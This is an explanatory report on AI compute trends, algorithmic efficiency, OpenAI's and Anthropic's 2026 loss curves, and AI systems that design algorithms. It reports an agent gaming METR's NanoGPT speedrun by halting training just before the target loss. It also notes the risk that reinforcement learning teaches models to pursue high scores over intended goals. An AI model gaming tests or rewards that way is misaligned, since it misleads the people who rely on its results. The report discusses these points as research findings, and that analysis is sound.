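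Chips' operations per joule and operations per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it used to, and power needs rise with spending even as chips become more efficient. OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, about threefold a year. Another five years at that rate would bring OpenAI to about 460 gigawatts, close to the average electricity use of the United States, so limits on power must slow this trend before 2030. OpenAI's own forecast, a capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, already implies somewhat slower growth.

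A gigawatt-scale data center also takes about two years to build, so plans for early 2028 are already fairly visible. In Epoch AI's data, the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that trend continued, the record would be 5 to 6 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. The largest site on Epoch AI's list for that date, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. A larger project could still emerge, but the known plans suggest slower growth.

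**Chip manufacturing.** TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

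Leading developers can expand their computing faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips produced. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI considers a simple case in which their share is 20% and their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would reach 40% in about two and a half years and roughly 80% in five. After that, their computing could grow only as fast as chip production allows. They would reach that limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also competed for the same chips. On this reasoning, chip supply would start to hold back the leading developers around 2028 to 2030.

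**High-bandwidth memory**, the fast memory that AI chips need, already limits their production. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it, and Epoch AI considers it perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. In December of that year, a Micron executive called the gap between demand and supply the worst in 25 years in the industry. The same companies supply memory for phones, cars and game consoles, so AI demand drove up memory prices for those products too. High prices encourage the makers to expand, but chip production can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing input.

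The big cloud companies were on course to invest nearly 700 billion dollars in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), though not all of it in computing. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Once investment exceeds that cash, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

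Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's projects and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth in computing power. Anthropic's revenue rose from an annual rate of 9 billion dollars to 30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which helps explain why investors are willing to provide the money.

Quadrupling computing power every year becomes much harder to fund a few years later. If worldwide AI investment is 1 trillion dollars in 2027 and price-performance improves by 49% a year, investment must grow 2.7-fold a year to sustain that pace, reaching 2.7 trillion in 2028, 7 trillion in 2029 and 19 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is between a sixth and a fifth of the world's current annual output. A shortage of capital would therefore probably end fourfold growth by about 2029, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster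 by then.

**Physical energy limits** are the most distant. In theory, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. By the figures in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), the H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so each operation uses about 250 million times that minimum. Real chips will never get close to the minimum, because an operation involves many bits and charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the present kind of chip could become about 200 times more efficient than it was then. At 40% a year, that improvement would take about 16 years, until around 2039.

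### Will growth slow before 2030?

Epoch AI says on its dashboard that the trends in training compute, cost and power appear set to continue through 2030. However, in Epoch's May 2026 analysis, Josh You concludes that the leading developers can't sustain their growth in computing "unless the world fundamentally changes soon", and expects that their growth will slow within a few years, that they will come to dominate the industry, or both.

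The two views are easier to reconcile for a single training run than for all of a developer's computing. If Claude's runs take up only a few percent of Anthropic's computing, the company could make them ten times larger without buying more chips, but it would have to do less research or serve fewer customers. Training compute could then stay on trend for another year or two after growth in the company's total computing had slowed.

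For the fleets, You's argument seems stronger because it relies only on the growth rates and the size of the economy, not on a forecast of technical failure. Its main uncertainty is how much revenue AI agents will generate. If that revenue justified several trillion dollars of investment a year, fourfold growth could last longer, though power plants and chip factories would still take years to build.

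Computing power would keep growing through a slowdown. Even if investment stayed flat, developers would keep adding chips, and each year's purchases would be about 49% more powerful than the last. McCandlish doubts that slower growth in training runs would slow the improvement of models, and thinks that improvement could speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

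## How far do better algorithms lower the cost?

A developer on a fixed budget would wait about eleven years for better chips alone to provide 90 times the computing power. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 2.8 every year, an equivalent gain would take about three years. That factor is much less certain than the hardware figures. Estimates of it vary with model size and with what counts as an algorithm, and loss figures that three companies published in late 2026 don't fit any steady rate.

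### The same accuracy with less computing

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers fix an accuracy and compare how much compute the best methods of different years needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019 a newer design, EfficientNet, could match it with 44 times less training compute. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have lowered the cost about 11-fold. (The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, works on the same principle. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the record fell from about 45 minutes to under two.)

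Language model researchers had no common target, so *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fits a scaling law to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. In its formula, a model's parameters and data count for more the later the model appeared, and the fit determines how much more. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Growth in compute still contributed more to the falling loss than better algorithms did.

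### Savings that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations behind the overall rate of progress. They took the total gain from 2012 to 2023 to be 22,000-fold, which means the compute needed halved about every nine months. Then they removed important innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models needed without them. These innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Others, for which the team relied on published results, added less than another factor of 10, so more than 99% of the supposed gain remained unexplained.

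The team found most of the gain by comparing designs at several scales. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a better scaling exponent than the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, so its advantage grew with compute. When the team extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the known innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

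A small difference in exponents is enough to cause this. Suppose two methods, one with an exponent of 0.15 and the other 0.18, perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP, so a researcher who tests both at that scale sees no progress. The first method needs 4 times as much compute to match the second's performance at 10^21 FLOP, and 16 times as much to match it at 10^24 FLOP.

This result is hard to reconcile with the Baidu experiments of 2017 and the theory of universal exponents, in which a new design shifts the curve without changing its slope. But Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found little difference in slope for many of the other innovations they tested, so the transformer may be a rare exception. If so, most later improvements reduce the computing needed by roughly the same factor at every scale.

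The analysis stops in 2023, and its largest item dates from 2017. It leaves out the newest methods, including those developers now use to prepare data and to train models to reason. The finding that small models improved slowly until 2023 may not hold for later years.

Scale also affects how a company should calculate its own progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company tests the 2026 methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result. The gain at that scale is 2.5-fold, and the rest of the apparent gain came from running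 the new methods at a larger scale.

The second calculation is the right one for estimating what algorithms would achieve if the supply of chips stopped growing. Davidson guesses that the rumored tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies were calculated the first way, but expects the error to be small because companies probably measure progress every few months, and compute grows little in that time. The companies haven't published the data that would confirm this.

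### Better data or better models?

Algorithmic progress usually includes better ways of selecting training data, and evidence from 2026 suggests that these matter more than model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one openly published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest ones drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by programs trained to identify pages that make a model better.

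Patel and Han compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because the models were trained on different text and their losses would not have been comparable. At the largest budget, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the six years, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, which suggests a combined gain of about 44-fold, coincidentally the same as in the AlexNet comparison.

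Both figures come from tiny models, trained with about a sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and could be quite different for large ones. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from carefully chosen text. A large model can learn from mediocre text too, and strict filtering may hurt it by leaving too little to learn from. The benefits of better design, on the other hand, often appear only in large runs. Patel and Han point out that much of the design work went into keeping long runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, which makes more compute usable but saves little at small scale.

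The following table converts the estimates to yearly rates. The last column combines each with the 49% yearly improvement in chips per dollar, and gives the years until a fixed budget is worth 90 times as much effective compute:

| Estimate | Period | Less compute needed, per year | Years for 90 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 3.1 |
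| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, small models | 2012–2023 | at most 1.5 times | at least 5.5 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, largest models | 2012–2023 | 2.2 times | 3.7 |
| Patel and Han, small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 4.4 |

Even the lowest rate of algorithmic improvement halves the eleven-year wait. If the rumored tenfold gains were real and continued, the wait would be 20 months. But none of these studies covers the large training runs of 2026, for which the best public evidence is the loss itself.

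### The loss curves of late 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's base models, which are its models as they stand after pretraining and before any later stage. The test set is code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. As perplexities, these are 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. (Code is much more predictable than ordinary prose, so the figures are far below Chinchilla's.)

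Pachocki links these levels to abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing, and models below 0.8 brought large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

Most of the decline after GPT-4 came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The step from 0.90 to 0.76 would have taken more than six years at the old rate, but takes 11 months at the new one.

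The factor of seven is a rough estimate. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), and the steeper line covers less than a year of models. In the earlier years, the loss also seems to have fallen in steps rather than steadily. It fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then hardly changed. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, had nearly the same loss. The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a loss of 0.876. From GPT-3.5 to the model with a loss of 0.76, the loss fell by an average of about 0.06 a year.

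Microsoft then tested its base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's test set. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that the model's loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Unusually, the two figures are directly comparable, because both companies split text into tokens in the same way.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4. It comes from different test data than OpenAI's, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, one reason they give for the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

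### Why the curve should have flattened

Under standard scaling laws, steady growth in effective compute produces smaller improvements each year. Suppose effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in Ord's example, and the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.178, as in the corrected Chinchilla formula. The reducible loss then shrinks by 36% a year. If GPT-4's reducible loss was 0.31, its successors should have lowered it by 0.11 in the first year, 0.07 in the second and 0.05 in the third, because each year removes the same share of a smaller remainder. For the yearly improvements to get larger, effective compute has to grow faster or the exponent has to increase.

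The same formula also shows how much effective compute the whole decline from 0.91 to 0.76 would take. The answer depends heavily on the unknown floor:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss, GPT-4 | Reducible loss, model at 0.76 | Effective compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 3 times |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 13 times |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 41 times |
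| 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 380 times |

The floor can't be much above 0.68 if OpenAI is right that its models will get there. These figures are rough because the exponent comes from older models and ordinary text. But at 12-fold a year, effective compute would have grown about 6,000-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, far more than any row of the table requires.

So the total improvement since GPT-4 isn't surprising, and if anything it is small. The timing is odd, because OpenAI's base models barely improved for nearly three years while the industry's computing and methods improved quickly, and then the models caught up much of the way within months. Ordinary growth in those months would have raised effective compute only about fourfold, which is too little to explain the improvement unless the floor is very low.

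### What happened in 2026?

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that fits this timing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In March 2026, near the bend in METR's chart, it finished a model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply the improved methods to a stock of chips that had kept growing. According to gw, the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for one or more larger runs, since outsiders estimate that the biggest runs take three to four months.

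gw doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for leaving it out. There is good circumstantial evidence for the stock of chips. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centers grew more than ninefold in 2024 and 2025. With chips getting 40% more efficient every year, that means almost 19 times the computing power, over a period in which the loss of most of its base models hardly changed.

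OpenAI similarly attributes the steep decline mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed to the design of the most recent models. Its post doesn't give the training compute of each model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the decline came from larger runs and how much from better algorithms. For instance, if the floor is 0.6, better algorithms have contributed a factor of 4 since GPT-4 if the 2026 run used 10 times GPT-4's compute, but a factor of 41 if it used the same amount.

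The decline could also be partly an artifact of the test. Toby Ord has raised this concern about the shape of the graph. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but considers it possible.

**The training data may have come to resemble the test data.** Training on more code, especially code like OpenAI's own, would lower the loss on this test set without making the model better at much else. Microsoft's MAI-2 reached 0.819, presumably without training on OpenAI's private code, which is some evidence that the improvement didn't come from that code alone. But Microsoft may also have added more code to its training data, and its model doesn't help to explain the final drop from 0.82 to 0.76. The same models' losses on ordinary prose would be a much better check.

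**The test set is small**, as OpenAI admits. Random error is unlikely to matter much, because every model is tested on the same code. If two models' losses on a token typically differ by half a nat, then even with only 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the difference in their average loss would be 0.005 nats, a tiny fraction of the decline in 2026. A more serious worry is that OpenAI's researchers have used this test set to guide their work. If they kept changes that happened to lower the loss on it, the models may have become slightly better at predicting this code than code in general. But this effect would probably be gradual and wouldn't produce a sudden bend.

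**The tokens changed.** OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary with GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for it. A larger vocabulary makes tokens longer on average, which raises the loss per token. If the new tokens were 5% longer, the loss of a model as good as GPT-4 would have risen from 0.91 to 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement that the chart doesn't show. This could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the decline in 2026, because the later models apparently use the same tokens.

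The remaining possible explanation is help from AI, but the timing makes it unlikely to explain the start of the acceleration. A model released in early 2026 had to begin training in 2025, with a design largely settled before the stronger AI agents of 2026 existed. Help from AI is a more plausible explanation for the later models. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR attributes most of a recent doubling in the pace of progress there to AI. OpenAI's description of AI's contribution as a "smaller part" may therefore not apply across the industry or remain true for long.

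Delayed research and unused chips therefore seem to best explain most of the decline, with AI contributing some of it toward the end. If that backlog caused the acceleration, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly again in 2027 as the backlog runs out. If AI is discovering better methods at a growing rate, the loss should keep falling as fast or faster, at least until it gets close to the floor.

### Gains that loss does not show

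The trend in OpenAI's loss changed in early 2026, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a break then. The best-known acceleration in the Epoch index came while OpenAI's loss was flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates that acceleration to April 2024, after which the best score grew 90% faster. The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

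OpenAI's models from those years show how little the two measures can have to do with each other. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Loss of the base model | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

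GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains. The loss of a base model can't register it. GPT-4.5 improved in the other way. Its lower loss went with a gain of 10 points over GPT-4o, without the training in long reasoning that o3 received. If every 0.028 of loss were worth 10 points, a base model would have needed a loss of about 0.84 to match o3 without such training, and OpenAI's base models didn't get that low until 2026. (That rate comes from a single pair of models, so it is only a rough guide.)

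Anthropic's models show the same thing on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and index scores of 130, 133 and 140, according to IT之家.

It is harder to explain why the indexes didn't speed up when the loss did. In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes. Techkoll reports that they offer this as a hypothesis, in a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. If they are right, progress in 2024 and 2025 came mainly from longer and better reasoning, while progress in 2026 came more from better base models. The indexes could then have risen steadily while the source of the gains changed.

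The lack of a break in the index scores is also consistent with the suspicion that the test is at fault. If OpenAI's models had only become better at predicting OpenAI's code, their loss would have fallen while their index scores stayed on trend. The mathematical results are evidence against this explanation, since they began with the model at 0.76. But Mowshowitz warns against reading too much into that timing, because nearly everything about the models was improving at once, including the stages after pretraining.

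The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the Epoch index by developer and finds that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to coding agents that help with research, but nobody proposed that explanation for OpenAI's, since the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both and reached Anthropic later. If so, a speedup in one company's scores is poor evidence that AI has begun to improve itself, and the same caution applies to OpenAI's loss.

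For open-weight models, researchers can estimate how much progress doesn't show up in loss, because anyone can download and test the models' parameters. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated in November 2026 that when base-model loss stays the same, open reasoning models improve on the Epoch index 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier does (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the best open models gain 10 points a year, models with no improvement in loss gain about 5. The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of training data.

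This matters for Pachocki's main proposal, that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can monitor their models better. Ivanov estimates that such a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, but isn't sure the estimate applies to the leading closed models, especially under an actual limit, when developers would put all their effort into the methods it still allows. Kaplan raises the same problem. Judged by loss alone, GPT-4.5 would have reached a limit before the more capable o3, and limits on pretraining would give companies a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

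## Can machines design better algorithms than people?

A machine could be better than people at designing algorithms in three senses. It could beat the best human algorithm for one well-defined problem, produce more improvement than people can on the same budget, or do the whole job of a research team, including deciding what is worth improving. There is now good public evidence about single problems and some about cost, but evidence about whole research teams has to come from inside the AI companies.

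### How a search finds an algorithm

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. The user supplies a description of the problem, a starting program (often a naive one), and an evaluator, which is code that runs any candidate program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

1. It picks some of the better programs from its database.
2. It shows them to a language model, which proposes changes to the code.
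3. The evaluator runs the new programs and scores them.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this to natural selection, in which the language model supplies the mutations and the evaluator selects which programs survive. A search that kept only the current best program would often get stuck, because a better design may score worse at first. AlphaEvolve therefore preserves variety with techniques such as separate populations, or "islands", according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

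The language model can be wrong most of the time, as long as the evaluator catches its mistakes. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 changes cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by about 11%.

DeepMind had built two forerunners of AlphaEvolve. AlphaTensor (2022) used reinforcement learning to master a game in which the moves make up a method for multiplying matrices. AlphaDev (2023) played a similar game with processor instructions as the moves, and found faster routines for sorting short lists. DeepMind had to design each system around one kind of problem, whereas AlphaEvolve can work on anything that a user can write as a program and score.

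Google has used AlphaEvolve, its AI system for designing algorithms, to make its own computing more efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists two of the results. A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing, and a kernel (a small program for one heavy operation) used in training Google's Gemini models became 23% faster. The faster kernel shortened Gemini's training by only 1%, which means it had taken up about 5% of the training time. These savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but the performance of AI chips per dollar improves by 49% a year, so each gain is equal to about a week of hardware progress.

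People still did much of the work. Experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions, according to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026). Google's choice of language model seems less important, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

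### The 3-SAT algorithm

Only a proof can show how an algorithm behaves on every possible input, because test runs cover only some of them. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean. In October and November 2026, AI systems proved two results of this kind about problems that people had studied for decades.

The first is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives a position for up to three switches, and at least one of those switches must be in its given position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n steps. The best method known in August 2026 took about 1.307^n, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026). With 100 switches, that reduces the number of steps from about 10^30 to 4 × 10^11, but each extra switch still adds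 about 31%.

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best algorithm would need exponentially more time as n grows. Hundreds of papers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems are hard too. On October 16 an internal OpenAI model refuted it by finding an algorithm that takes less than exponential time. The algorithm also counts the solutions. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked the proof in Lean the next day. Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same date, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

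Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, told AFP that almost nobody outside the field would notice any immediate consequences. He also expected AI to do most of the problem solving and people to verify and explain the answers, at least until the next year's models came out (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

The practical effect is small because the gain is asymptotic, so it is certain only for large enough inputs. Suppose a new algorithm took 2^(10√n) steps, an invented formula that grows more slowly than any exponential. It would become faster than the 1.307^n method at about 670 switches, where both would need around 10^78 steps, more than any computer could finish.

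### The exponent of matrix multiplication

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, n for each of the n² entries in the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A program can split a large matrix into four blocks and each block into four more, so the saving repeats at every level. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the count falls from 1.07 billion to 282 million, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

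The number of multiplications in Strassen's method grows as n^2.807 for n-by-n matrices. The method takes 49 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applying the new method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices would give an exponent of 2.79. But theorists already had methods with much lower exponents for very large matrices, with a record of about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't be below 2, because the result has n² entries.

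On October 2, 2026 an OpenAI model lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 OpenAI published a proof that it can't go any lower. Any such calculation needs at least n^2.25 / 2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, outlines the argument, which works by contradiction:

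1. A circuit can check a list for repeated items by sorting it and comparing neighbors.
2. If the exponent were below 9/4, certain identities would make it possible to compress many such circuits, each with its own list, into one.
3. The compressed circuit would be smaller than the minimum size for this task, which is impossible.

Lean has checked the result for methods without division, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). Strassen proved in the 1970s that divisions can't lower the exponent for real or complex numbers.

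Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that the argument also included a minimum size for circuits that check a list for repeats, and that this minimum grows faster than the list. Researchers had sought a bound of that kind since the early 1970s. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that OpenAI hadn't announced the bound and that Zamir doesn't know whether anyone there had noticed it.

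### Would faster multiplication make neural networks cheaper?

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs that processes 10,000 tokens at once multiplies two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. The standard method uses n^3 multiplications for two n × n matrices, which is 10^12 here, while a method that used n^2.25 would need 10^9.

But an exponent leaves out constant factors. If the new method took a million times n^2.25 operations, it would beat the usual one only for matrices with more than 100 million rows. At 16 bits per number, one such matrix would fill 20 petabytes, the fast memory of about 1,500 of the Nvidia racks in the Kimi example. IT之家's *OpenAI 再度抛出重要数学成果* (2026) adds that real speed also depends on memory access, how much of the work can run in parallel, and the chip's design. For instance, fewer multiplications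 would hardly speed up a model generating text for only a few users, because memory bandwidth already limits its speed.

The lower bound is too low to explain why neural networks take so much computation to run. At a width of 10,000 the minimum is half a billion multiplications, and current practice uses 2,000 times as many. But the bound does limit how much a faster method of matrix multiplication could slow the growth in computation as predictions get more accurate. The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that halving the reducible loss takes a model with 7.3 times the parameters, which in the Chinchilla family would be about 2.2 times as wide. The advantage of an ideal method grows as the 0.75 power of the width, so it would be 1.8 times greater for the larger model. Halving the loss would then take about 27 times as many multiplications instead of 49.

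So even a perfect method for multiplying matrices would leave the amount of computation rising steeply as predictions get more accurate. A larger improvement would have to come from networks that need fewer, smaller or only approximate matrix products. The bound doesn't apply to those networks, because it covers exact products of arbitrary matrices.

### What does a one-percent gain cost?

Training methods are closer to the problem of prediction, and the best public record of them is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a small language model until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. They must use eight H100 chips but can change almost everything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

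The largest ideas came from people. One of them, a new optimizer called Muon, cut training time by 21%, and developers later used it to train models with up to a trillion parameters. One AI contribution replaced slow loops with faster library calls, for a gain of about 1.2%, and another merged two chip operations into one, for a gain of about 0.9%.

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to compare the cost of improvements made by people and by machines. Two prolific contributors said that six of their records, which added up to a 9.8% gain, had taken them 142 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind the other records, then scaled those estimates up to match the contributors' own figures. Each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. That cost hardly changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

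The real total is probably higher. METR estimates that all contributors together spent 1,650 hours, but this excludes about 500 hours that one contributor also reported spending on thinking and talking about ideas.

METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a March 2026 record, each with up to $10,000 to spend on running the model and its experiments. Agents typically improve a program quickly at first and then slow down, while people's progress per dollar stays about the same. An agent therefore achieves more than people on a small budget and less on a large one. METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the two achieve equal improvement.

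The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero, because their apparent gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
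| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At METR's middle estimate, the best agent was worth 22 hours of human work, or about three working days. The contest as a whole had taken roughly $250,000 worth of labor. Nor would the contest have accepted everything the agents produced. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments of the same few settings. Its solution also stopped training part of the network just before the loss reached the target, a trick too closely fitted to this one test to be useful elsewhere. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. (The maintainer did like one of GPT-5.5's ideas, a faster way of loading data, which the model found by examining how long each training step took.)

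The comparison is unfair to the agents in some respects. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of their costs, partly because METR gave them 32 chips to use continuously, while the human contributors mostly used one. The starting program also already contained some AI-made improvements. METR doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much, since it wouldn't help the agents find better ideas. The test also leaves out people working with AI, which is how most research is now done.

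It is not known how newer models would do. METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder points out, and METR's *Notes* listed no follow-up by mid-November. Anthropic says that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends than Opus 4.8, which would lengthen its horizon. But other tests don't reliably predict horizons, and at least one newer result would be hard to compare, because models trained later may have read about the records they are meant to beat. METR found this problem when it started agents from a November 2024 record and some could name the improvements that came next.

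### Easy gains and hard ones

If an agent can do 22 hours of human work for less than people charge, it seems that a developer could run it a hundred times and get a hundred times the progress. Cunningham and Shetty explain why this fails. In their model, improvements are like apples on a tree, and an agent is a robot that picks quickly but can reach only the lower branches. The share of apples left on the tree is

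λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

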